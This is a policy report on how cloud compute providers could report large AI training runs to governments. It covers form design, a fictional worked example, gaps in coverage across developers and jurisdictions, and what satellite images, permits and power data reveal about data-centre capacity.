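An estimate without an error range can be useless near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a provider reports 0.9 × 10²⁶. If the report is accurate to within 10%, the true figure is below the threshold. If it is accurate only to within 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁶, and officials can't tell whether the run has crossed the threshold. An agency could borrow the EU's standard, which lets developers choose their estimation method if the result is accurate to within 30% and they keep a record of how they got it, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues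 Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

A short list of options would be enough to describe the kind of task: initial training, later training, serving users, a mixture, work unrelated to AI, and unknown. Without the "unknown" option, providers would sometimes have to guess. An agency could also specify when providers should presume that a customer is training a model. Commerce asked in 2024 which warning signs should lead a provider to presume that a foreign customer was training a large model, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. A rule might require providers to presume training whenever a customer keeps 30,000 linked chips busy for a month. That would make reports more consistent but would also mislabel some large services for users as training, so the provider should state whether its answer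 is based on the presumption or on measurements.

The terms a report uses for confidence need definitions. "High" might mean that the provider expects to be right at least nine times in ten, and "medium" at least six times in ten. Heim and colleagues worry about the consequences of wrongly flagging a customer to a regulator. A provider that can enter "initial training, medium confidence, customer not yet asked" can report a doubtful case without accusing anyone.

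The customer's confirmation is weaker evidence when the customer and the provider have close financial ties. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warn that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The ownership entry should therefore include any stake the provider has in the customer.

### What to leave out

By default, a provider's report should contain no code, training data, model design or product plans, because the provider would have to inspect its customer's work or demand the information to get them. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to work without access to code or data. They expected a strong industry backlash against anything more intrusive, and cited the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as a sign of how companies react to such demands.

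Competition is another reason. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also sells rival models. If Anthropic had to give Google a release date for the report, it would be giving that date to a competitor.

An agency that wants to know whether a model is dangerous will eventually need some of this information, but it can ask the developer for it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would require developers to hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details on request. That demand may be too broad, but it goes to the company that has the material. Officials can learn from the provider's report which company to ask and when.

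Some personal and financial details can also stay with the provider. Egan and Heim's list of possible identity checks includes the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of key staff and owners. The provider may need these to verify identities, but the agency needs only the names for a routine notice. A routine notice can leave out card numbers and logs of internet addresses too. These are useful for tracing a hacker or a front company, and the provider could supply them if officials had a reason to ask.

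### Contested entries

**Stated purpose.** Egan and Heim concede that providers would have difficulty verifying what customers say they use computing for. An entry such as "AI research" could truthfully describe almost any use. The entry is still useful if the customer and the provider choose from the same list of tasks and the form shows both answers. Officials can then ask about specific discrepancies, such as when a customer says it is serving users but the provider thinks it is training a model.

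**Security measures.** The argument for including security measures is that a thief who steals the weights gets the whole model, and early notice leaves time to fix weak protection. But a provider knows only about its own part of the security, which Heim and colleagues explain is usually the buildings, hardware and network. The customer decides who can log in and protects its own data. A provider could state once a year which security standard each site meets, and the agency could ask the customer about the rest. The January form asked the provider for the customer's history of breaches, but the provider would mostly know only what the customer chose to tell it.

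**Links to other providers.** Officials would like to know whether a customer also rents chips elsewhere. The provider often doesn't know, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such information. They recommend official guidance on what is allowed. An agency that receives every provider's reports could match the customers itself, so providers would not have to discuss them with one another. When hardware is resold, a provider can name the company it leases from and may be able to identify subtenants. The report should include those names, because otherwise two companies may report the same chips.

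### A short notice or one long form?

A single long form gives officials everything in one document. But the January proposal required the provider to certify its answers as "true, correct, and complete", even though the form included estimates about a run that might not have started. A careful company would probably have used most of its 15 days to collect answers from the customer and have lawyers check them.

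Reporting under the September proposal would have begun with a short email, so officials would have had to wait for details. The deadlines for answering BIS's questions could add up to 51 days, not counting the time BIS took to read each reply. In 51 days, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips running at 34% of their peak speed could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

A better design would combine the speed of the short notice with the most useful facts from the long form. The provider would send the minimum report within days, and the agency would then ask each question of whichever company could answer it. The provider would certify that its recorded facts were accurate and that it had made its estimates by a stated method. It could explain that method in a yearly document rather than in every report. The January proposal included a similar requirement, under which providers had to send Commerce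 a yearly certification of their identity checks, describing their tools for detecting large training runs.

### Corrections, updates and reports of no activity

A correction fixes something that was wrong when the provider filed it, and an update records something that has changed since. The January proposal gave providers 15 days to correct an error after learning of it, but set no schedule for updating a report that had become outdated. The September proposal included quarterly notices, but its section on corrections covered only incomplete answers that BIS had sent back.

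A rule for providers should have both, and the agency should keep every version of a report. Suppose a training run's expected end date moves from May to August. If officials can see only the latest date, they can't tell whether the provider mistyped the month or the developer decided to train three months longer.

Reports of no activity would let officials distinguish a provider with nothing to report from one that forgot to file. The September proposal required them, but the January proposal had no equivalent for training runs, so a cloud company that filed nothing might have had no such customers or might not have checked. These reports would be more informative if they also gave the size of the provider's largest job that quarter, such as 31 million H100-hours. Officials could then see how close that job came to the roughly 83 million H100-hours that 10²⁶ operations require.

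### Common formats and customer numbers

Heim and colleagues consider standardized reporting crucial for catching developers who split their work among providers. Every provider would need to count chips rather than whole computers, state peak speed at the same numerical precision, and count operations by the same convention. Reports should also be machine-readable so that software can compare them. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill on frontier developers, already includes this requirement for the reports developers would publish about their models.

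Names are a poor way to match customers across providers, because a developer may sign one contract through its parent company and another through a subsidiary. The January form included a "customer identifier", but listed it among the payment details. If each provider had entered its own account number there, the same developer would have had different numbers at Amazon and Oracle. Egan and Heim suggest using a tax number or its equivalent.

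The FRONTIER Act would create a register that could serve the purpose better. Large developers would have to list all their business names, their main address and US offices, and three contact people. Privately held developers would also have to name everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. All large developers would have to renew their entries every year, or sooner if the information changed materially. The agency could give each registered company a number and require providers to use it, with a second number for the corporate group.

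The bill has been with House committees since July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Even if it passed, the register would cover only developers above the bill's minimums for revenue and AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It might not include a little-known newcomer, which is the kind of customer that officials would most want to hear about. The agency would therefore have to issue a number to an unregistered customer when a provider first reported it.

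### A fictional report from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Lindel Labs rents 50,000 chips from a provider called Harrowgate Cloud and starts a large job on 1 March 2027. Under the rule in force, Harrowgate must send a notice within 15 days of the start, an update on each quarterly date, and a closing report within 15 days of the end. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second.

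Harrowgate files its first notice on 11 March, covering ten full days. It hasn't yet measured how efficiently Lindel uses the chips, so it assumes 34% of peak speed, with a margin of 30% either way:

50,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ OP per second × 0.34 × 864,000 seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ OP

| Entry | First notice, 11 March | Update, 15 April | Closing report, 14 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report number | HC-014 | HC-014, update 1 | HC-014, closed |
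| Customer | Lindel Labs, no. 412 | Same | Same |
| Controlling owner | Lindel Holdings; Harrowgate has no stake | Same | Same |
| Contacts | One named person at each company | Same | Same |
| Site | Harrowgate's Marlow Flats data centre | Same | Same |
| Chips | 50,000 of one type | Same | Same |
| Network | All chips linked at 400 gigabits per second | Same | Same |
| Start | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
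| End | Expected 29 May | Expected 8 June | Ended 8 June |
| Chip-hours so far | 12 million | 54 million | 120 million |
| Operations so far | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Error range | 2.6 to 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 to 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 to 4.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Average speed (OP per second) | 4.3 × 10¹⁹, assumed | 5.0 × 10¹⁹, measured | 5.0 × 10¹⁹, measured |
| Likely task | Initial training | Initial training | Initial training |
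| Confidence | Medium | High | High |
| Confirmed by customer | Asked, no reply yet | Yes | Yes |

An official can calculate from the first notice that a 90-day run at this speed would reach about 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, with a range of 2.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁶. By April, Harrowgate has readings from the chips that show Lindel achieving 40% of peak speed, accurate to within 10%. At 40%, Lindel would have performed 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations in the first ten days. That is within the range Harrowgate gave at the time, so the first notice did not need correcting. The final total is at the top of the official's forecast because the chips ran faster than Harrowgate had assumed and Lindel trained for ten days longer than planned.

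The closing report ends the file on this job, but Lindel may not have finished the model. On 10 June, Lindel starts another job on 20,000 of the same chips. Harrowgate can't tell whether this is reinforcement learning or a service for users, so it opens a new file, enters "unknown" for the task and lists HC-014 as a related report.

### How a bad entry would mislead

If Harrowgate's first notice had instead described "large-scale AI work, around 10²⁶ operations, ending in the second quarter", officials would not have known whether Lindel was training a model or serving one, or whether 10²⁶ was the total so far or the total planned. The end date could have been any day from 1 April to 30 June.

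Duplicate reports can lead the agency to overcount. If Harrowgate leases the chips from another company and both report the job, an official who adds up the reports will count 100,000 chips and 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The official might conclude that Lindel is training two models, or one twice as large. The agency can also overcount a single provider's job if its software treats the update and the closing report as new jobs. Adding the three totals gives 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 50% too many, because each total already includes the one before.

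Reporting the number of computers as the number of chips could hide the run. Lindel has 6,250 computers with eight chips each. If a clerk enters 6,250 as the number of chips and calculates the operations from that, the forecast for the 90 days falls from 3.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.1 × 10²⁵. That is well below a threshold of 10²⁶, so an official sorting reports by size might never open this one.

The agency can catch such mistakes if the form includes figures that have to agree. In ten days, 6,250 chips can run for only 1.5 million chip-hours, but Harrowgate's billing system shows 12 million, so software could reject the form at once. The same kind of check reveals a discrepancy in BIS's own cost estimate for the January proposal. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS put the government's cost of reviewing notifications at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, two staff members for each, ten hours per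 person and $102.30 an hour. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000. The published total would be right if each person took four hours. Readers can see this only because BIS printed the inputs.

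## Which frontier training runs would the reports miss?

For training runs above the reporting threshold, the gaps depend mostly on how a government words the rule. A US rule limited to foreign customers, like the January 2024 proposal, would probably miss every run by the five leading American developers. A rule for all outside customers would cover OpenAI's runs and most of Anthropic's, but not the runs that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do on their own hardware. A rule for all large users, including a provider's own teams, would cover all five developers, although three of them would mainly be reporting on themselves. None of these rules would cover a Chinese company training in China.

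### Who trains on whose hardware

OpenAI trains on other companies' machines. On 23 November 2026, Oracle said in a statement that OpenAI had trained "Astra-6", evidently GPT-6 Astra, at Oracle's Abilene campus. The model had been released 81 days earlier. Under a reporting rule, Oracle would have told the government around the time training began.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train mainly on their own hardware. Epoch AI covers 96 large AI data centres and ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first by computing power, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Abilene is second with about 1 million. The next three are Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana (818,000), Microsoft's in Atlanta (769,000) and one of Google's in Pryor, Oklahoma (637,000).

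Some training runs use more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, whereas xAI trained Grok 3 at a single location.

It is harder to tell which Chinese developers' runs the reports would miss. Heim and colleagues list ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the world's largest cloud companies, so all three can train on their own machines. They could also rent capacity abroad, and there is little reliable public information on how they divide their largest runs between owned and rented machines.

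### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangements of the five, and they are unusually well documented because it plans to sell shares on the stock market. In September 2026 it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the company's confidential prospectus.

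| Partner | Planned spending | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Leased equipment |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Cloud computing |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Nvidia-based computing |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Cloud computing |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | AI computing capacity |

These figures soon went out of date. By late October the SpaceX agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also describes commitments to two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that on 2 November Anthropic put its total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion,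 nearly all of it for computing. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Even such detailed filings don't show which supplier will host the next frontier model. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips across several clouds, so it can train with one supplier, serve customers from another, and change this later. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, notes that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. But research and development includes experiments as well as final training runs.

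The filings can also leave out names. Anthropic reported buying $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter but didn't name the supplier. SpaceX reported about $5.0 billion of revenue in the same quarter from an unnamed "Customer B". Cape Fear Advisors points out that neither filing links the purchase to the revenue, though Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Investors can manage without the name, but an agency trying to work out who is training what needs it, and a provider report would include it.

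### Coverage under three legal wordings

The table assumes that a US rule applies to American companies and that each run is above the threshold.

| Developer | Outside customers only | Foreign customers only | All large users, including own teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes in the cloud; unclear at leased sites | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Probably not | Yes, reported by Google |
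| Meta | Only on rented machines | No | Yes, mostly reported by Meta |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | Yes, reported by its own company |
| Chinese developer renting from a US cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese developer using its own machines in China, or a non-US provider's abroad | No | No | No |

Heim and colleagues recommend extending the role of compute providers to domestic customers working at the frontier, whom a foreign-customer rule leaves out.

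The "probably not" in the table refers to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If a British subsidiary obtained computing from Google in its own name, lawyers could argue that it was a foreign customer. A government that wanted those reports would do better to require them explicitly in the rule.

An outside-customer rule would also treat competitors unequally. SpaceX would have to report Anthropic's training on its machines but not its own training, and Google would be in the same position. Developers that rent computing would have their plans reported to the government, while rivals with their own data centres would not. That would give the renters another reason to move their training to data centres of their own. If they did, the rule would cover less frontier training each year.

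### When the provider is also the developer

The rule for all large users removes that difference, but a company's report on itself gives the government no independent evidence. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may not always be reliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

An agency could partly make up for this by requesting sales records from the companies that supplied the hardware. Meta and SpaceXAI mainly use Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's records would show roughly how many each has. Google designs its own chips, so the agency would need records from their manufacturers. If a developer had received half a million chips but reported no large job for six months, officials would have good reason to ask how it was using them. But sales records show only what a company could train, so a developer that reported one large run and left out another might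 still escape notice.

### Who is the provider at a leased site?

Anthropic is moving away from relying entirely on the large clouds. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the sites and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini reports that the company expects this to be a growing share of its investment in computing. Anthropic will therefore control a great deal of hardware that it doesn't own. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

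At such a site, one company may own the chips and another may run the building, while Anthropic decides what the machines do. It isn't obvious which is the compute provider. Under the January 2024 proposal, the owner of a building that housed someone else's machines would not have had to report, and a firm that leases out chips might argue that it supplies equipment and finance, not a computing service. If a rule required reports only about outside customers and used those definitions, possibly nobody would have to file.

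The broader rule would at least require Anthropic to report as the user. But if Anthropic moved a training run from Amazon's cloud to a leased site where only the user had to report, the government would lose Amazon as a second source. Self-reporting could therefore become more common even if no developer bought a data centre.

A government could avoid this by giving the main duty to report to whichever company operates the machines from day to day. It could also require the chips' owner and the building's operator to confirm the number of chips and the date they went into service, which they could do without knowing anything about the model.

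Resale adds more companies to the chain. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Microsoft supplies computing to Anthropic and also rents some of its own AI chips from others. Lambda depends on a landlord, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda ends if it fails to secure the lease on its facility. A rule should err towards asking too many companies to report, because the agency can remove duplicates but would receive no report if every company in a chain assumed that another would file one.

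The chain can also change quickly. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. An agency that relied on a yearly list of who supplies whom could look for a run at a site the developer had already left.

### Foreign and government clusters

A national rule can apply to companies from that country, to machines on its territory, or to both. A rule worded like BIS's September 2024 proposal could include an American company's cluster in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company's cluster there. The January proposal covered less abroad because it left out the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. A Chinese developer's rental from one of those subsidiaries would have generated no report, despite the "yes" in the table for US cloud companies.

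The United States could extend reporting to more foreign providers by making it a condition of buying American chips, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for some providers. That works only while those providers need the chips and the United States is willing to withhold them. Alternatively, other governments could adopt matching rules and share the reports they receive. Satellite images may reveal a large foreign site, but officials would still need someone to tell them who was using it.

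Governments may also exempt their own clusters and those that contractors run for classified work. This is reasonable, since the customer's name, the location and the dates could all be secret. But a frontier model trained for an intelligence agency could still be stolen or behave dangerously, and the officials responsible for AI safety might not know it existed. The five developers above appear to train their main models on commercial hardware, so the exemption would currently cause the reports to miss few frontier training runs. If that changed, providers could send classified reports to a few officials with security clearance.

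### Combining reports from several providers

A developer can divide its work among sites or providers so that no single provider sees all of it. Kryś and colleagues think this would be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information.

If all providers reported to one agency and used the same ID number for each customer, the agency could combine the reports on Anthropic from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and any smaller suppliers to find the company's total computing use. The agency should also combine each provider's sites, because a run like GPT-4.5's could be missed if every building were assessed separately.

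The combined figure would not show whether all those machines were being used for one model, so officials would have to ask the developer. It would also be incomplete if one supplier was abroad and outside the rule, or if a customer had concealed its ownership. These problems are smaller for the best-known developers than for a newcomer. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep leading in developing the most advanced models, because training them still takes vast numbers of chips. If they are right, an agency could cover most frontier training runs with reports from perhaps a dozen companies.

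### Would reporting push training abroad?

Critics of provider rules argue that customers will move to countries without such rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that their own scheme depends on several countries adopting it.

The location of existing hardware suggests that American developers would not move abroad quickly. The five sites with the most computing power in Epoch AI's data are all in the United States, and 36 of the 96 sites are in five states: Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. By electrical power, the four largest sites are American, and the fifth, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, has 473 megawatts, less than half as much as New Carlisle. Epoch AI compiles the list from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build data centres, so the list may undercount sites in countries that publish less, such as China.

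Existing contracts make it expensive to move a training run to a foreign provider. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses their capacity, so if it moved a run it could end up paying for both. Avoiding a few weeks of paperwork a year would save very little by comparison. The contracts may allow Anthropic to use sites outside the US, but the suppliers are American companies, so a reporting rule could still cover those sites if it included the suppliers' subsidiaries.

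The objection is stronger for developers outside the United States, because suitable foreign capacity already exists. If Nusajaya held as much computing per megawatt as New Carlisle or Abilene, it would equal roughly 370,000 to 590,000 H100s, many times what a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. A foreign developer choosing between an American cloud and a site like this could easily prefer the site because it wouldn't report the developer, especially if the developer already feared losing access to American services.

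New data centres are also easier to move than existing ones. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments on 2 November, or 24% of the total, either depended on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval or came with a right to terminate. Nearly all of those payments are due after September 2027. A duty to send a short notice would probably have little effect on where companies put this capacity compared with the availability of power and chips. If they expected the notice to turn into a licence that could delay training, they would have a much stronger reason to build elsewhere.

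## What do satellite images, power permits and other public signals already show?

Outsiders can often spot a large AI data centre a year or more before it can train anything, using public signals such as satellite images, permits, company filings, electricity records and news. These signals usually show where a site is, who owns it and roughly how much computing it can hold, but they rarely show who is using the chips, whether that customer is training a model, or when a training run begins.

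### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI's older dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered more than 500 systems but relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. For its current database, launched in November 2025, it also uses images and permits to check what companies say. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process, which has five main steps:

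1. Find the site. Leads come from announcements, news, social media and other databases. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, analysts searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana.
2. Read the images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans.
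3. Check the documents. Backup generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Applications may also include blueprints.
4. Convert cooling to power. The chips' electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw.
5. Convert power to chips and speed. If the owner hasn't disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of what the company has been buying.

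The last two steps use three formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

peak speed = number of chips × peak OP per second per chip

IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's capacity by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

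The model's cooling estimate for a Google building in Omaha closely matches a figure derived from a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Equipment specifications suggest that Epoch AI's model for estimating power could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of it. But it had tuned the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140.

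Misidentifying equipment causes worse errors. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers had 13 American sites at its launch, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI now counts 99 sites in several countries, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in total. These sites account for an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

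### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is one of the best-documented sites. Images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Six sources put the total power of each of its eight buildings between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Crusoe, which built the site, has disclosed 103 megawatts of IT power and 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building.

At 8-bit precision, each chip has the computing speed of about 2.54 H100s, so one building equals about 127,000 H100s and all eight equal about 1.02 million. An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which puts the site's peak at about 2.0 × 10²¹.

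It is harder to tell when each building started work. The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Images show land clearing | None |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars neatly parked; Crusoe soon announces that the first phase is live | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | A state filing gives this completion date for Building 2, and images fit it | 206 MW |
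| 24 March 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 look complete, but few cars are parked there | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | A month has passed since Oracle said 200 MW was operating | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle tells investors that it has delivered six buildings | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | No announcement; the date assumes the last two buildings took as long as earlier ones | 824 MW |

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operating. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied that only two were, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction to the timeline. The estimate had been about twice the true figure because two buildings that looked finished from above were not yet in full use. Oracle owned the chips and could have given the correct number at any time.

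### What an image analyst looks for

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that has long used satellite images to study nuclear sites, has published a guide called *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A trained image analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database wrote it. Identifying most of the features in the guide requires images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks, while backup generators look like rows of plain containers without fans. A huge building with trucks and loading areas around it, but none of this equipment, is probably a warehouse. Analysts can sometimes estimate the number of server racks from the foundations, but only before the roof goes on.

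The guide compares company statements with images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and images from the day before support that. In April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion that August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. It had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

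In late 2024, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use because they can't easily show how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they draw. FAS accepts that images can't show what is inside a building but says they can help check construction and produce broad estimates of capacity. The Ajman case supports FAS's narrower claim. FAS also considers images poorly suited to finding unknown sites or tracking activity at finished ones, and clouds can block the view for long periods.

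### Horinger, where no provider reports

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is harder to assess because Epoch AI had no chip count from the company. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) started with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had far too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings remained, with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT capacity.

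Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were turning. From signs like these, they concluded that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates their power at 170 megawatts, after allowing for reports that only about 76% of the area's racks are occupied.

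Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Nobody outside Huawei can check that estimate against a real count, so the Horinger case illustrates how much the method can estimate but doesn't test its accuracy. Even so, the range is narrow enough to be useful. If one job used every chip at 34% of peak speed, the site would reach 10²⁶ operations in 43 days on the central estimate and in 96 days at the low end. An official could be fairly confident that Horinger can train a model above the American threshold within about three months.

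It is unclear whether anyone is training a frontier model on the campus. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and inference, and the campus probably has many kinds of users. A report from Huawei could have named the largest customer, but Huawei has no duty to file one with a foreign government.

### Electricity, permits, chip sales and leaks

Requests for grid power can reveal an expansion before it happens. In May 2025 the utility in Memphis said that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at its Colossus site and had asked for another 150, which the utility expected to supply that autumn. FAS found a third substation in images, and it was about the right size for the extra power.

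The permit for the same site covered fewer than half of the gas turbines there. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but in April 2025 people who had hired a plane to photograph the site counted 35. The company started removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

Electricity statistics can also reveal growth in countries that publish few permits. In Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is 85.2% more than a year earlier and an average of about 920 megawatts. But the city had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, and the total doesn't show which of them grew.

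Chip sales help check how much computing power a company could have. Exact figures are often unavailable, so Epoch AI's sales database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Sales figures don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI has to infer what is inside buildings like those at Horinger.

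News leaks occasionally reveal who will use a data centre and for what, which satellite images don't show. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. It intends to use them to serve its models and has no current plans to train on them. The site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The public therefore has this information more than a year ahead, but it comes from unnamed people, and DeepSeek could change its plans once the chips are running.

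### A bill to publish power and water data

Much of this evidence depends on which local authorities put their records online. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S.5054, would make part of it standard by requiring operators to disclose their electricity and water use. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, mainly to create this requirement and to remove a tax break for AI data centres. It would cover every site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, except those that serve only the federal government.

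The operator would have to file estimates for the first year at least 180 days before opening. After that, it would report its monthly electricity and water use, peak power demand, backup generators and long-term power contracts for each calendar year. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports. Confidentiality agreements could not block these disclosures, and the agencies could ask electricity and water utilities for the same information. An operator that knowingly filed a false report could be fined up to $100,000 a day.

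With its 25-megawatt threshold, the bill would reveal almost any American site where a developer could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in a few months. A site at the threshold with Abilene's type of equipment could hold about 8,500 Blackwell chips, which would take 160 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at 34% of peak speed.

It would be much less useful for timing. Operators would have until 31 December to report on the previous calendar year, so the figures for January could arrive 23 months later. If a state had opted in, the 180-day notice would go to the state instead of the federal agencies, and the state would have to pass it on only once a year. Operators would not have to name their tenants, count their chips or describe the computing.

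Senator Durbin's earlier bill, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the same 25-megawatt threshold and would add five-year projections. But states would pass only anonymised, combined data to federal agencies, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*. Federal officials could not use those totals to find a particular site.

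### How early the first signal comes

At Abilene, the first building was working 16 months after land clearing. Horinger's first building took 20 months. Epoch AI found that companies at the sites in its original database needed 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. Later milestones give shorter but more reliable notice. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished, if the cooling and power equipment is ready by then.

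The first signal can come even longer before a model's release. Land clearing at Abilene began almost 23 months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it trained there. Images of Ajman show construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project, although an analyst would have had little reason to look there then.

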